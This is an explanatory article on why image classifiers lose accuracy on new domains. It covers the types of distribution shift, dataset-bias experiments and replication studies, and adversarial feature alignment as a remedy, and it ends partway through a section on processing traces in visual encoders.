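# Why image classifiers fail on new domains, and adversarial feature alignment as a remedy

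## What changes when a classifier meets images from a new source

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "dog". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train on thousands of labeled pictures by adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the correct labels. Such a network can be very accurate on new pictures from the same collection but much less accurate on pictures of the same things from elsewhere, such as drawings of animals when it was trained on photographs. Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that studies this loss of accuracy and tries to reduce it. One of its best-known techniques, adversarial feature alignment, trains the classifier so that a second network cannot predict which collection a picture came from using the classifier's internal description of it.

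*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) divides a classifier into a feature extractor and a label predictor. The feature extractor turns the pixels into a vector of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand of them. These numbers, called features, are the network's internal description of the image. The label predictor, in its simplest form, is a single final layer that computes a score for each class by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the products, then returns the class with the highest score. With two classes, such a layer draws a flat boundary through the space of features, with horses on one side and dogs on the other. The layer receives only the features, not the image itself. If a drawing of a horse produces features unlike those of any photograph in the training set, it lands in a region where no example constrained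 the boundary, and the side it falls on is partly a matter of luck.

Training makes the average error on the training images small. The user wants something else, a small expected error on all future images, and statistical theory connects the two under one condition. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give the simplest version of the guarantee. Suppose training chooses among M possible classifiers using n independent images. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

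true error ≤ training error + √( (ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

With a million candidate classifiers, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.03, so the true error exceeds the training error by at most three percentage points. With 100 images the term is about 0.30, which makes the guarantee too loose to be much use. A neural network has continuously adjustable weights, and so infinitely many candidates, so theorists replace ln M with other measures of complexity, but they still assume that the training and test images come from the same distribution. The proof needs this assumption because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can be from the expectation under the distribution the sample was drawn from. The inequality doesn't limit the distance to the expectation under any other distribution, even with more training images from the original source.

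Testing a classifier on images held back from its training collection does not show how it will perform on images from a new source, because the test images share the origin of the training images. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates this with a roadside detector for self-driving cars. Its developers added synthetic training images from a game engine, and the detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had rendered every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned to recognize that texture.

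### Domains and the ways they differ

A domain is a source of images with its own distribution of pictures and labels. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, write this distribution as p(x, y), the probability of meeting picture x together with label y. Two domains share the same possible inputs and labels but differ in these probabilities. The source domain supplies the labelled training images, and the target domain is where the user wants the classifier to work. Domains can differ more subtly than photographs and drawings do. For example, a hospital's new MRI scanner creates a new domain because the vendor, calibration and acquisition protocol all alter the images. Software trained on scans from other machines tends to do worse on the new ones.

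The joint probability p(x, y) of an image x and its label y factors in two ways. It equals p(x) p(y | x), the probability of the image times the probability of the label given the image, and it also equals p(y) p(x | y), the proportion of the class times the distribution of images within that class. Shifts are usually named according to which of these factors changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(x), differs between domains, but the distribution of labels for a given image, p(y | x), stays the same. Suppose the source has 900 photographs and 100 drawings, and the target has 100 photographs and 900 drawings, with equal numbers of horses and dogs in each of these four groups. A classifier that gets 95% of photographs and 60% of drawings right scores 91.5% on the source and 63.5% on the target. The classifier was already weak on drawings, but the source contained too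 few of them to lower its average much.

A classical remedy is to weight each source image by how common its kind is in the target relative to the source. In the example, each drawing would count nine times and each photograph one ninth. According to Kouw and Loog's review, weighting helps in the long run only when the chosen family of classifiers cannot represent the true rule; if it can, a classifier trained on enough unweighted data will learn that rule anyway. For many image problems, the more serious obstacle is a lack of overlap. If the source holds only photographs and the target only drawings, the source has no drawings to weight up, and the ratio of probabilities that defines their weight becomes infinite. Methods that change the features aim to avoid this problem by finding a representation in which the two kinds of picture overlap.

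Label shift is a change in class proportions, p(y), while the distribution of images within each class stays the same. Suppose 80% of horses and 20% of dogs in a set of photographs have a long face. In a source with 500 of each animal, 400 horses and 100 dogs have long faces, so 80% of long-faced animals are horses. If the target has 100 horses and 900 dogs, 80 horses and 180 dogs have long faces, so 69% of long-faced animals are dogs. Labeling long-faced animals "horse" and the rest "dog" is still right for 80% of the target images, but answering "dog" every time would be right for 90%.

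*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) motivates the problem with a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays. The detector is trained on data from a year in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, and the following January it reports pneumonia in 5% of patients. The disease looks the same on an X-ray as before, so its frequency has probably changed. Because pneumonia was so rare in the training data, the detector is biased against reporting it, and the true figure may well be above 5%.

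Conditional shift is a change in the relation between features and labels. Suppose each domain contains equal numbers of horses and dogs, and one feature records whether there is grass in the background. In the source photographs, 80% of horses and 20% of dogs stand on grass. The illustrator of the target drawings put most horses in stables and most dogs on lawns, so the figures there are 20% and 80%. A classifier that labels images with grass as horses and the rest as dogs is right for 80% of the source images and 20% of the target images. Half the images in each domain have grass, so this feature alone cannot identify an image's domain. Unlabelled drawings described only by this feature, however many there were, would not reveal that its relation to the labels had reversed.

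The literature uses the term "conditional shift" in two ways. Kouw and Loog's review uses it as another name for concept shift, a change in p(y | x), as when doctors begin to count further symptoms as a "complication". *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) uses it for a change in p(x | y) with class proportions fixed, and Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, likewise mean a change in the distribution of inputs within each class. The grass example satisfies both definitions. The move from photographs to drawings satisfies only the second when the input is the whole picture, since a drawn horse looks different from a photographed one but is still correctly labelled "horse". Whether p(y | x) changes therefore depends on how the input is described. A person who sees the whole drawing has no trouble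 with it, and the relation between picture and label is unchanged, but that relation is reversed for a classifier that has reduced the picture to the presence of grass.

Real pairs of domains usually mix these shifts, and no adaptation method can work without some restriction on the mixture. The textbook chapter gives an example in which the images stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. A learner without new labels could not detect the change. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) also starts from the premise that target labels cannot be predicted without an assumption about how the domains are related. Every adaptation method makes such an assumption, explicitly or implicitly. A common one is that a single classifier could do well on both domains.

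### Learning without target labels

Adversarial alignment most often addresses unsupervised domain adaptation, in which the learner has labelled images from the source domain and unlabelled images from the target domain, and must make few errors on the target. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, describe someone who has an accurate classifier for animal photographs and a collection of unlabelled animal drawings. The word "unsupervised" refers only to the target, since the classifier still learns mostly from the source labels. The standard setting also assumes that both domains contain the same classes.

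The main reason to adapt without labels from the target domain is that images are easy to collect but can be slow to label. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (Wilson and Cook, 2018) cites a collection of street scenes in which labelling each image pixel by pixel took about an hour and a half. Synthetic street scenes come with labels, which makes them an attractive source of training data for a classifier that will then be adapted to real scenes. The unlabelled target images provide information about p(x) in the target, and so about how they differ from the source images, but no direct information about p(y | x).

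The missing labels also make it hard to choose between versions of a classifier. Someone who trains twenty versions with different settings cannot measure which one does best on the target, so they have to rely on a validator, a score computed without target labels. Researchers have labels for their benchmark images and can use them to pick the best version, which Musgrave and colleagues call the oracle method. This method shows the highest accuracy an algorithm can reach, which may be well above what a user would get.

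Domain generalisation is a related but harder problem in which training uses no target images and typically draws on several labelled source domains.

To interpret an adapted model's accuracy, we can compare it with that of two other models. The source-only model trains only on labelled source images. The other trains on labelled target images, and shows roughly what accuracy would be possible if target labels were available. Ganin and colleagues report both accuracies for a task where the source images are handwritten digits and the target images are the same kind of digits over patches of colour photographs, which they judge only slightly harder for a person to classify. On the target images, the source-only network got 52.25% right and the network trained on the target got 95.96%, which leaves a gap of almost 44 percentage points for adaptation to close.

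Researchers often report the share of this gap that a method closes, but the gain in accuracy also depends on the size of the gap. When the same researchers trained on computer-generated digits and tested on photographed house numbers, the two reference points were 86.74% and 92.20%. Closing half the gap would add less than 3 points here, compared with 22 in the first case. Ganin and colleagues note that treating the upper reference point as a ceiling assumes that target data are abundant and the shift is considerable. With only a few hundred labelled target images, a model that also learned from a large source might beat it.

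Despite its name, a source-only model is sometimes trained on other data too. For the two office-object collections described below, Musgrave and colleagues started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a very large set of labelled photographs, and then trained it further on the source. Such a network has already been trained on many kinds of picture, so its accuracy on the target reflects more than the source images.

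### The image collections

Most of the experiments on adversarial alignment draw on a handful of public datasets:

- MNIST contains images of single handwritten digits on a plain background.
- MNIST-M, which Ganin and colleagues made from it, lays those digits over random patches of colour photographs by taking the absolute difference of the two images at every pixel.
- SVHN contains photographed house numbers, with cluttered backgrounds and varied lettering.
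- Office-31 has 31 categories of object in three domains: product pictures from Amazon, photographs from a digital SLR camera and webcam shots. It is small, with 2,817 images in the largest domain.
- Office-Home, which Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, introduced because earlier collections were too small for deep networks, has about 15,500 images of everyday objects in 65 categories and four domains: Art, Clipart, Product and Real-World.
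- VisDA, the dataset of a 2017 competition, pairs synthetic renderings of objects as the source with real images as the target.
- DomainNet covers many more categories in styles that range from photographs to sketches, and *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018) presented it as by far the largest domain adaptation dataset of its time.
- WILDS, from 2021, gathers shifts that arise in actual use, such as those between hospitals or between the locations of wildlife cameras.

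In several of these collections, researchers chose or created the difference between domains, so a method that works on digits with coloured backgrounds may not work on images from a new hospital.

### Two claims about domain information

Ganin and colleagues based their method on a principle from domain adaptation theory that features are good for transfer when no algorithm can learn to tell from them which domain an image came from. The case for this principle as a remedy depends on two claims that need separate evidence.

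Finding domain information in a classifier's features does not show that this information causes the classifier to fail on a new domain, because features can carry it without affecting the labels. Suppose one feature records whether an image is a drawing, and the final layer gives that feature a weight of zero. A second network could use the feature to identify the domain of every image without error, even though the feature has no influence on any label.

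The second claim is that removing the information fixes the failure. This could be false even if the first claim is true, because removing it might also destroy information the classifier needs to tell horses from dogs. A rise in accuracy after alignment would not prove the first claim either, since the extra training objective might help in another way, such as by keeping the network from overfitting the source images.

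## How datasets differ and how much accuracy is lost between them

Researchers can compare image datasets by training a classifier on one and testing it on images of the same categories in another, which measures how much accuracy is lost. They can also train a classifier to name the dataset an image came from, which measures how easy the datasets are to tell apart. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) used both methods to look for dataset bias, meaning systematic differences in how people chose, photographed or labelled the images that distinguish one dataset from others covering the same categories.

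### Training on one dataset and testing on another

The first experiment used six datasets with labelled cars and people: SUN09, LabelMe, Caltech-101, MSRC, ImageNet and PASCAL VOC 2007. SUN09 and LabelMe consist mostly of whole scenes, and Caltech-101 and MSRC mostly of single objects. For each dataset, Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to decide whether an image contained a car, using 500 images with cars and 2,000 without. They then tested it on 50 images with cars and 1,000 without from each of the six datasets, and averaged the results of 20 runs. The classifiers, which predated deep learning, counted small visual patterns in an image and passed the counts to a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes.

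The scores are average precisions. The classifier ranks all the test images by how likely they seem to contain a car, and its score is high when the images with cars come first. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one would score about 5 here because about 5% of the test images contain cars. Each row of the table is a training dataset, and each column is a test dataset.

| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC |
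|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 |
| LabelMe | 14.7 | 34.0 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | 96.9 | 42.1 |
| MSRC | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | 68.4 |

The classifiers averaged 53.4 on the datasets they were trained on and 27.5 on the others. The one trained on Caltech-101 dropped the most, from 96.9 on Caltech-101 to an average of 26.7 on the others.

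Some classifiers scored higher on a new dataset than on the one they were trained on. The PASCAL car classifier scored 35.2 on PASCAL but 43.9 on ImageNet and 44.2 on Caltech-101. When the task was to find people, the ImageNet classifier scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 on the other five datasets, a "percent drop" of −63%. The average rose because of Caltech-101 and MSRC, where it scored 76.7 and 61.0. On the other three, it scored between 8.9 and 11.8.

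The percent drop compares scores on different test images, so it mixes the effect of changing datasets with the difficulty of the new one. Comparing scores within a column of the table avoids this, because the test images stay the same and only the training data change. On ImageNet's test images, the person classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 and those trained on other datasets averaged 13.1, so training on another dataset did lower the score. For PASCAL cars, the row shows a drop of only 7%, from 35.2 to 32.6, but the column shows that the classifiers trained on the other five datasets averaged just 22.7 on PASCAL's test images. The column comparison is also the relevant one for domain adaptation, because it compares a model trained only on the source with one trained on the target. The overall fall from 53.4 to 27.5 is not affected by differences in test difficulty, because each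 dataset counts equally as a test set in both averages.

### Four kinds of dataset bias

Torralba and Efros suggest four causes for the losses:

- Selection bias comes from which images enter a dataset. One collection may favour street scenes, another landscapes or the results of keyword searches.
- Capture bias comes from how photographers take pictures. They tend to put the object in the centre, and a web search for "mug" at the time returned almost only mugs with the handle on the right.
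- Label bias comes from vague categories. One annotator may write "grass" where another writes "lawn".
- Negative-set bias comes from the images that do not show the object. A car classifier also learns from pictures without cars, and any dataset has only a small sample of everything in the world that is not a car.

Selection and capture bias mainly cause covariate shift, while label bias changes which label counts as correct for a given image. Negative-set bias changes the distribution of images within a class such as "not a car". It can also let a classifier rely on an object's surroundings. For example, if every boat in the training data is on water and few other pictures show water, the classifier can learn to detect water instead of boats.

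Of the four causes, Torralba and Efros isolated only negative-set bias. They trained object detectors, which have to locate the car within the image, on each dataset and tested them on cars from the same dataset mixed with negatives from all six, keeping the number of negatives unchanged. The score fell from 67.6 to 53.8 for SUN09, from 62.4 to 51.3 for LabelMe and from 56.3 to 47.1 for PASCAL. For ImageNet it rose from 60.5 to 65.2, perhaps because ImageNet's own negatives were so varied. The negatives therefore account for some of the loss on some datasets, but the experiment does not show how much of the rest is due to each of the other three causes.

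The researchers also compared how many training images a detector needs from different datasets to reach the same score on one of them. For detecting cars in PASCAL, one LabelMe example was worth about a quarter of a PASCAL example. In every pairing they measured, an example from another dataset was worth less than one from the dataset being tested.

### Modelling the bias, and better features

If each dataset is a biased sample of the same visual world, a learner with several datasets might be able to separate what they share from what is peculiar to each. Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, tried this in 2012. Their classifier for an object in dataset i uses the weights

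w_i = w_vw + Δ_i,

where w_vw is a set of "visual world" weights common to all the datasets and Δ_i is a bias vector for dataset i alone. Training requires the common weights to classify the images of every dataset, and the combined weights w_i to classify those of dataset i. A penalty on the size of Δ_i controls how far each dataset may depart from the common weights. For a new dataset, the user drops the bias vectors and keeps w_vw.

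Khosla and colleagues trained on three of four datasets (PASCAL, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09) and tested on the fourth, for five kinds of object. The common weights beat an ordinary support vector machine trained on the three pooled datasets in 24 of 25 comparisons, but the overall gain was only 2.8%. Each dataset's bias vector was better than the others at picking out that dataset's images, although the researchers had trained the vectors only to help recognize objects.

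Neural networks soon provided much better features. In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) compared DeCAF features, which come from an early network trained on ImageNet, with an older description based on counts of local patterns. In one test they trained on 40 classes in Caltech-256, a successor to Caltech-101, and measured accuracy there and on the same classes in ImageNet and SUN. With the older features, accuracy was 25% on Caltech-256 and averaged 12% on the other two datasets. With DeCAF features, it was 73% on Caltech-256 and averaged about 38% on the other two.

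Whether DeCAF reduced the bias depends on the measure. The percent drop fell slightly, from 51.5% to 47.9%, but the difference in percentage points grew from 13 to 35. Tommasi and colleagues prefer a measure based on the difference, because a 75% drop from a score of 100 does not mean the same as a 75% drop from 25. By that standard, DeCAF made the bias worse. It is still the better choice for classifying the other two datasets, where it tripled accuracy. Part of that gain may come from overlap between DeCAF's training data and the ImageNet test, but accuracy on SUN alone also more than doubled, from 9% to 20%.

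With the older features, the method of Khosla and colleagues usually did better than pooling all the training images, but with DeCAF features it usually did worse. Tommasi and colleagues suggest that more detailed features bring out the differences between datasets and leave less in common for such a method to use.

### Repeating the collection of ImageNet

A classifier can lose accuracy even on a deliberate copy of a dataset. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed as closely as they could the process that produced ImageNet's test images. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick out those that showed the right object. On the resulting 10,000 images, existing classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate classifier fell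 from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

One suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the original test images. In that case the newer models, which had had more opportunity for such tuning, should have lost more. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on the new images closely followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

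A slope above 1 means the better models lost slightly less accuracy. This makes tuning an unlikely explanation, although it could still have lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount.

The choice of photographs mattered much more. For each image, the researchers recorded the share of workers who selected it as an example of its class. In the main test set, this share averaged 73%, close to the 71% they measured for the original images, and accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. In a second set, the share averaged 85% and accuracy fell by 3.2 points. In a third set, of the photographs that workers selected most often, accuracy rose by 2.1 points. All three sets contained correctly labelled images from the same pool, yet average accuracy differed by up to 14 points between them.

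*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the main set matched the original less closely than it seemed to. Only about ten workers judged each image, so the share who chose it depended partly on chance. The new photographs came from a pool with many doubtful images, whereas ImageNet's had already been screened. Among images chosen by eight of ten workers, a new one was therefore more likely than an old one to be a doubtful image that had scored well by chance. When 40 workers judged each image, the average share who chose it was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.

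Much of the drop thus came from images that people also find less clear. A classifier trained on the new kind of image would also be less accurate on them, so no adaptation method could recover the whole loss. On object classes, however, the models lost more accuracy than people did. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people to do the full task. On these classes, the five people were more accurate than the best model by 4 points on the original images and 11 points on the new ones.

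### The drop for current pretrained models

Many classifiers now build on networks pretrained on far larger collections. One such network, CLIP, was trained to match images from the web with their captions. It can classify an image without training on ImageNet's labels by comparing the image with the name of each class. *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025), a survey, lists a common version of CLIP at 66.7% on ImageNet, 60.8% on the replicated test set and 46.2% on sketches of the same classes. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts about 54% on the replicated set for a model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, so CLIP's accuracy fell less than half as much as expected. Its accuracy on sketches was still about 20 points lower than on ImageNet.

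The same version of CLIP scored 74.0% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from, so the score doesn't show that renditions are easier for CLIP than photographs.

Pretraining continues to improve. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced a network that learns from unlabelled images. With a single classification layer trained on ImageNet, the network scored 10 points higher than its predecessor, DINOv2, on renditions, 6 points higher on sketches and 13 points higher on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult images.

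Classifiers can still lose much of their accuracy on more specialized images. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) reports that a classification layer trained on DINOv2's features had a macro-F1 of 0.721 within a dataset and an average of 0.451 over 18 pairs of training and test datasets. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives every class equal weight, however rare. Older convolutional networks scored 0.719 and 0.436, so the newer features made almost no difference. The paper attributes the loss to differences in how the photographs were taken and in how common each disease was. The comparison of networks doesn't establish that explanation, but it shows that a strong pretrained network was not enough to prevent the loss.

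Part of the drop in accuracy between datasets can come from class lists that don't match. In *Few-Shot Learning Pipeline for Monkeypox Skin Disease Classification Using CNN Feature Extractors* (2026), a classifier choosing among six classes got 44% right on a dataset that contained only four of them. When the choice was limited to those four, accuracy was about 57%, not far below the just over 60% achieved within a dataset. Matching the lists does not always help this much. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) counts only the labels that each pair of datasets shares, yet detectors still did far worse on new datasets than on the ones they were trained on. The losses also depended strongly on which dataset in a pair supplied the training images.

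### Naming the dataset

In their other experiment, Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets and trained a classifier to name the dataset. The classifier was right on 39% of new images, against 8% by chance, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. Some of this was expected because the datasets had different purposes and covered different scenes. But a classifier shown only cars cropped from five datasets still named the source 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Caltech-101 favoured side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and LabelMe's cars were often partly hidden by small objects.

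Datasets have since become much larger and more varied, but classifiers have also become better at telling them apart. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) used three datasets built for pretraining general-purpose networks: YFCC, from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, from the wider web. With a million training images from each, a modern network correctly identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. A tiny network with about 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to browse the labelled training images.

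The accuracies are for images the networks had never seen, so the networks had not just memorized their training images. As a further check, Liu and He divided YFCC at random into three artificial "datasets". A network could memorize which dataset each training image belonged to when there were few images, but it did no better than chance on new ones.

They also tested whether the network was using technical traces, such as those left by image compression, by altering the training and test images to disrupt them. Accuracy was still 78.1% after strong blurring, 75.1% with heavy noise and 68.4% when they reduced the images to 32 × 32 pixels. They concluded that the network was using more than low-level traces.

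Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, looked for what else the classifier might be using. They converted images from the same three collections into forms that each keep only some of the information, and trained a new classifier on each form.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Images compressed and rebuilt by a neural network | 77.4% |
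| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated depth at each pixel | 73.1% |
| Type of object at each pixel | 69.8% |
| A paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
| A sentence describing the image | 63.8% |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The average colour only | 48.5% |
| Chance | 33.3% |

The average colour helps tell the datasets apart because YFCC's images are darker than the others. The descriptions are the clearest evidence that the datasets differ in content, because a separate model wrote them and the classifier saw only the text, which can hardly retain traces of compression or resizing. According to the descriptions, YFCC has more outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has more products, logos and plain backgrounds. Zeng and colleagues conclude that content is a major part of the bias.

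### Traces of the original image size

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the high accuracy comes mostly from the size of the original files. Typical image size differs among the three collections. Networks need inputs of a fixed size, here 224 × 224 pixels, so software shrinks large images and enlarges small ones. Enlarging a small image fills in new pixels between the old ones and leaves it smooth, while shrinking a large one packs fine detail into fewer pixels. The resized image therefore still shows signs of its original size. This would explain how a tiny network could beat people at the task.

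Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three different networks to identify the source of images from the same collections, and these reached 84% to 87% accuracy. Most of the images they misclassified had sizes common to more than one collection. The researchers then gave the trained networks generated textures that showed no objects. Of 1,000 textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. Of those at 640 × 640, a common size in CC, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. The networks could clearly respond to size when an image had no other cues, but this doesn't show how much they relied on it in real photographs, which also have content.

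Two further experiments used real photographs, but neither completely separates size from content. In one, the researchers shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 × 224, and accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%. Shrinking also destroys real detail, which could explain some of the fall. In the other, they shrank and enlarged each image, then subtracted the result from the original, leaving only what resizing had changed. Networks trained on these differences reached 88% to 89%, higher than on the photographs themselves. But the differences include the fine edges of objects, and Zeng and colleagues had found that outlines alone are enough for 73% accuracy.

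Saleknia and Sabokrou proposed a test that measures differences in content without training on the names of the datasets. They computed each image's features with DINOv2, reduced them to 20 numbers and used an algorithm to group the images into three clusters. They then matched clusters to datasets in whichever way gave the highest accuracy. Accuracy was 47% with three datasets, against 33% by chance, and 31% with five, against 20%. The same procedure recovered the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small object pictures, with 82% accuracy, so it can find groups when they are distinct. Larger versions of DINOv2 improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 but not on the web collections.

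At least one technical trace also had no effect on the clusters. The researchers used another network to enlarge DataComp images and sharpen their detail without changing what they showed. Clustering the enlarged images and the originals into two groups scored 50%, no better than chance. A single layer trained on the same DINOv2 features separated them 77% of the time, so the features did contain the trace, but it was too small a part of them to determine the clusters.

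The same property means that clustering can miss real differences in content. Suppose two datasets each contain equal numbers of animals and vehicles, but one shows them all indoors and the other all outdoors. If the features differ most between animals and vehicles, two clusters will follow that division and match the datasets only half the time, even though the background alone identifies the dataset. The 64% to 66% accuracy that Zeng and colleagues obtained from written descriptions suggests that something similar happened with the web collections. Their content probably differs more than the 47% from clustering suggests, but less than the 85% from ordinary classifiers does. The two studies found the same differences. Among the images that clustering assigned correctly, CC's mostly showed people, clothing or interiors, DataComp's showed products or graphics, and YFCC's showed outdoor scenes.

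The balance may differ for other kinds of images. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025), classifiers identified the source of chest X-rays with high accuracy, relying mainly on brightness and texture rather than anatomy.

### Telling datasets apart and transferring between them

A classifier that can identify which dataset new images came from shows only that the datasets differ. The domain classifier in adversarial alignment has the same task and can use any trace that helps, including the original size of the images. Training the features so that this classifier fails could remove such traces but leave the differences that cause errors. Testing on another dataset measures how much accuracy a user would lose, but it doesn't identify the cause.

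Collections that are hard to tell apart sometimes also transfer well to each other. Liu and He measured how accurately an image's source could be named in all 20 combinations of three collections out of six. Accuracy was below 80% in only four combinations, all of which included both DataComp and LAION, which are drawn from the same archive of web pages. Because the six collections have no common set of labels, the researchers tested transfer by training networks to match altered copies of the same image and comparing their losses, where lower is better. On LAION, the loss was 1.78 for a network trained on LAION itself, 1.80 for one trained on DataComp, and 2.76 for one trained on YFCC.

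Tommasi and colleagues found that a classifier can perform well on a new dataset even when that dataset is easy to tell apart from the one it was trained on. They compared ETH80, which contains objects, some of them toys, photographed in a laboratory, with MSRCORID, which contains photographs of real objects. A classifier using DeCAF features almost never confused the two datasets. Yet a car classifier trained on ETH80 had an average precision of 93.5 on MSRCORID, compared with 99.7 for one trained on MSRCORID itself. On ETH80, the classifier trained on MSRCORID scored 95.8, and the one trained on ETH80 scored 100.

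Cow classifiers did not transfer between the same two datasets. A classifier trained on ETH80 scored 4.1 on MSRCORID, where one trained on MSRCORID scored 97.2. The MSRCORID classifier scored 9.3 on ETH80, where the ETH80 classifier scored 91.9. Each test had only 18 pictures of cows, but the gaps are far too large to be explained by the small sample. Tommasi and colleagues point out that cows vary more in shape and pose than cars do. The negatives also explain part of the drop for the MSRCORID classifier, whose score on ETH80's cows rose from 9.3 to 51.5 when the test used negatives from MSRCORID. With negatives from ETH80, the ETH80 classifier's score on MSRCORID's cows stayed below 5.

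## Whether domain information in the features causes the failure

The networks in the dataset-naming experiments learned to find traces of an image's origin because researchers trained them to. A network trained only to recognize objects may also keep such traces in its features. If it then makes mistakes on a new domain, there are at least three possible explanations:

- The final layer relies on domain information. Some feature differs between photographs and drawings, the final layer gives it weight, and so the scores change with the domain even when the object is the same.
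- The features carry domain information harmlessly. The final layer ignores it, as with the zero-weight feature described earlier, and the mistakes have some other cause.
- The features lack what the target needs. A network that learned to tell horses from dogs by the colour of their coats would have nothing to go on in a line drawing, whatever its final layer did.

A domain classifier could succeed in all three cases, but two other experiments can help distinguish them. The first changes the domain cue in an image without changing the object, for example by pasting the same horse onto a different background. If the prediction changes, the classifier relies on the cue. The second freezes the feature extractor and trains a new final layer on labelled target images. If the result is about as accurate as a network trained entirely on the target, the features already contained the necessary information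 and the old final layer used it badly. If accuracy stays low, either the information is missing or a linear layer cannot extract it. This second experiment needs target labels, so it cannot serve as a remedy in unsupervised adaptation.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a classifier has two features. The first, s, is +1 for horses and −1 for dogs in both domains. The second, m, is 0 for every source photograph and 1 for every target drawing. The final layer computes

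score = 2s + wm

and answers "horse" if the score is positive. Since m is 0 throughout the source, w has no effect on any source score. The training error is the same whatever w is, so source training leaves it undetermined.

If w is 3, a drawing of a horse scores 2 + 3 = 5 and a drawing of a dog scores −2 + 3 = 1. Both scores are positive, so the classifier labels every drawing a horse. If w is 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and it labels every drawing correctly, as it would for any w between −2 and 2. The feature m identifies the domain perfectly in all these classifiers, so a domain classifier would be equally accurate on the one that fails and the ones that work. Removing m would fix the failing classifier without improving the others. Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks all the weights, would also fix it, because nothing in the source data would stop w from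 shrinking to 0.

A classifier can also fail when its features contain no domain information, as in the earlier grass example. In another version of that example, a single cue b is +1 when there is grass and −1 when there is not, and it matches the class (+1 for horses, −1 for dogs) in 90% of source images and 10% of target images. With equal numbers of horses and dogs, half the images in each domain have grass, so a domain classifier would do no better than chance and adversarial alignment would have nothing to correct. But a classifier that predicts the class from b would still be 90% accurate on source images and only 10% accurate on target images.

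If the features also included s, a domain classifier could check whether s and b agree. They agree in 90% of source images and 10% of target images, so the classifier would be right 90% of the time, even though neither feature alone gives any information about the domain.

Real datasets contain cues like b. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (Erukude, 2024) describes an earlier comparison of object-recognition datasets in which networks saw only a small, seemingly blank patch of background from each picture. The networks still identified the object's class more often than chance on every dataset. The effect was largest for objects photographed under controlled conditions.

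### Traces of compression and cameras

An encoder is a network that turns images into features for other systems to use, often without further training. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders. Some were trained on labelled images, some on unlabelled images (as DINOv2 was), and some on images with captions (as CLIP was). They compressed, sharpened or resized images in ways that people often cannot see, then trained a linear classifier on the frozen features to identify which setting they had used.

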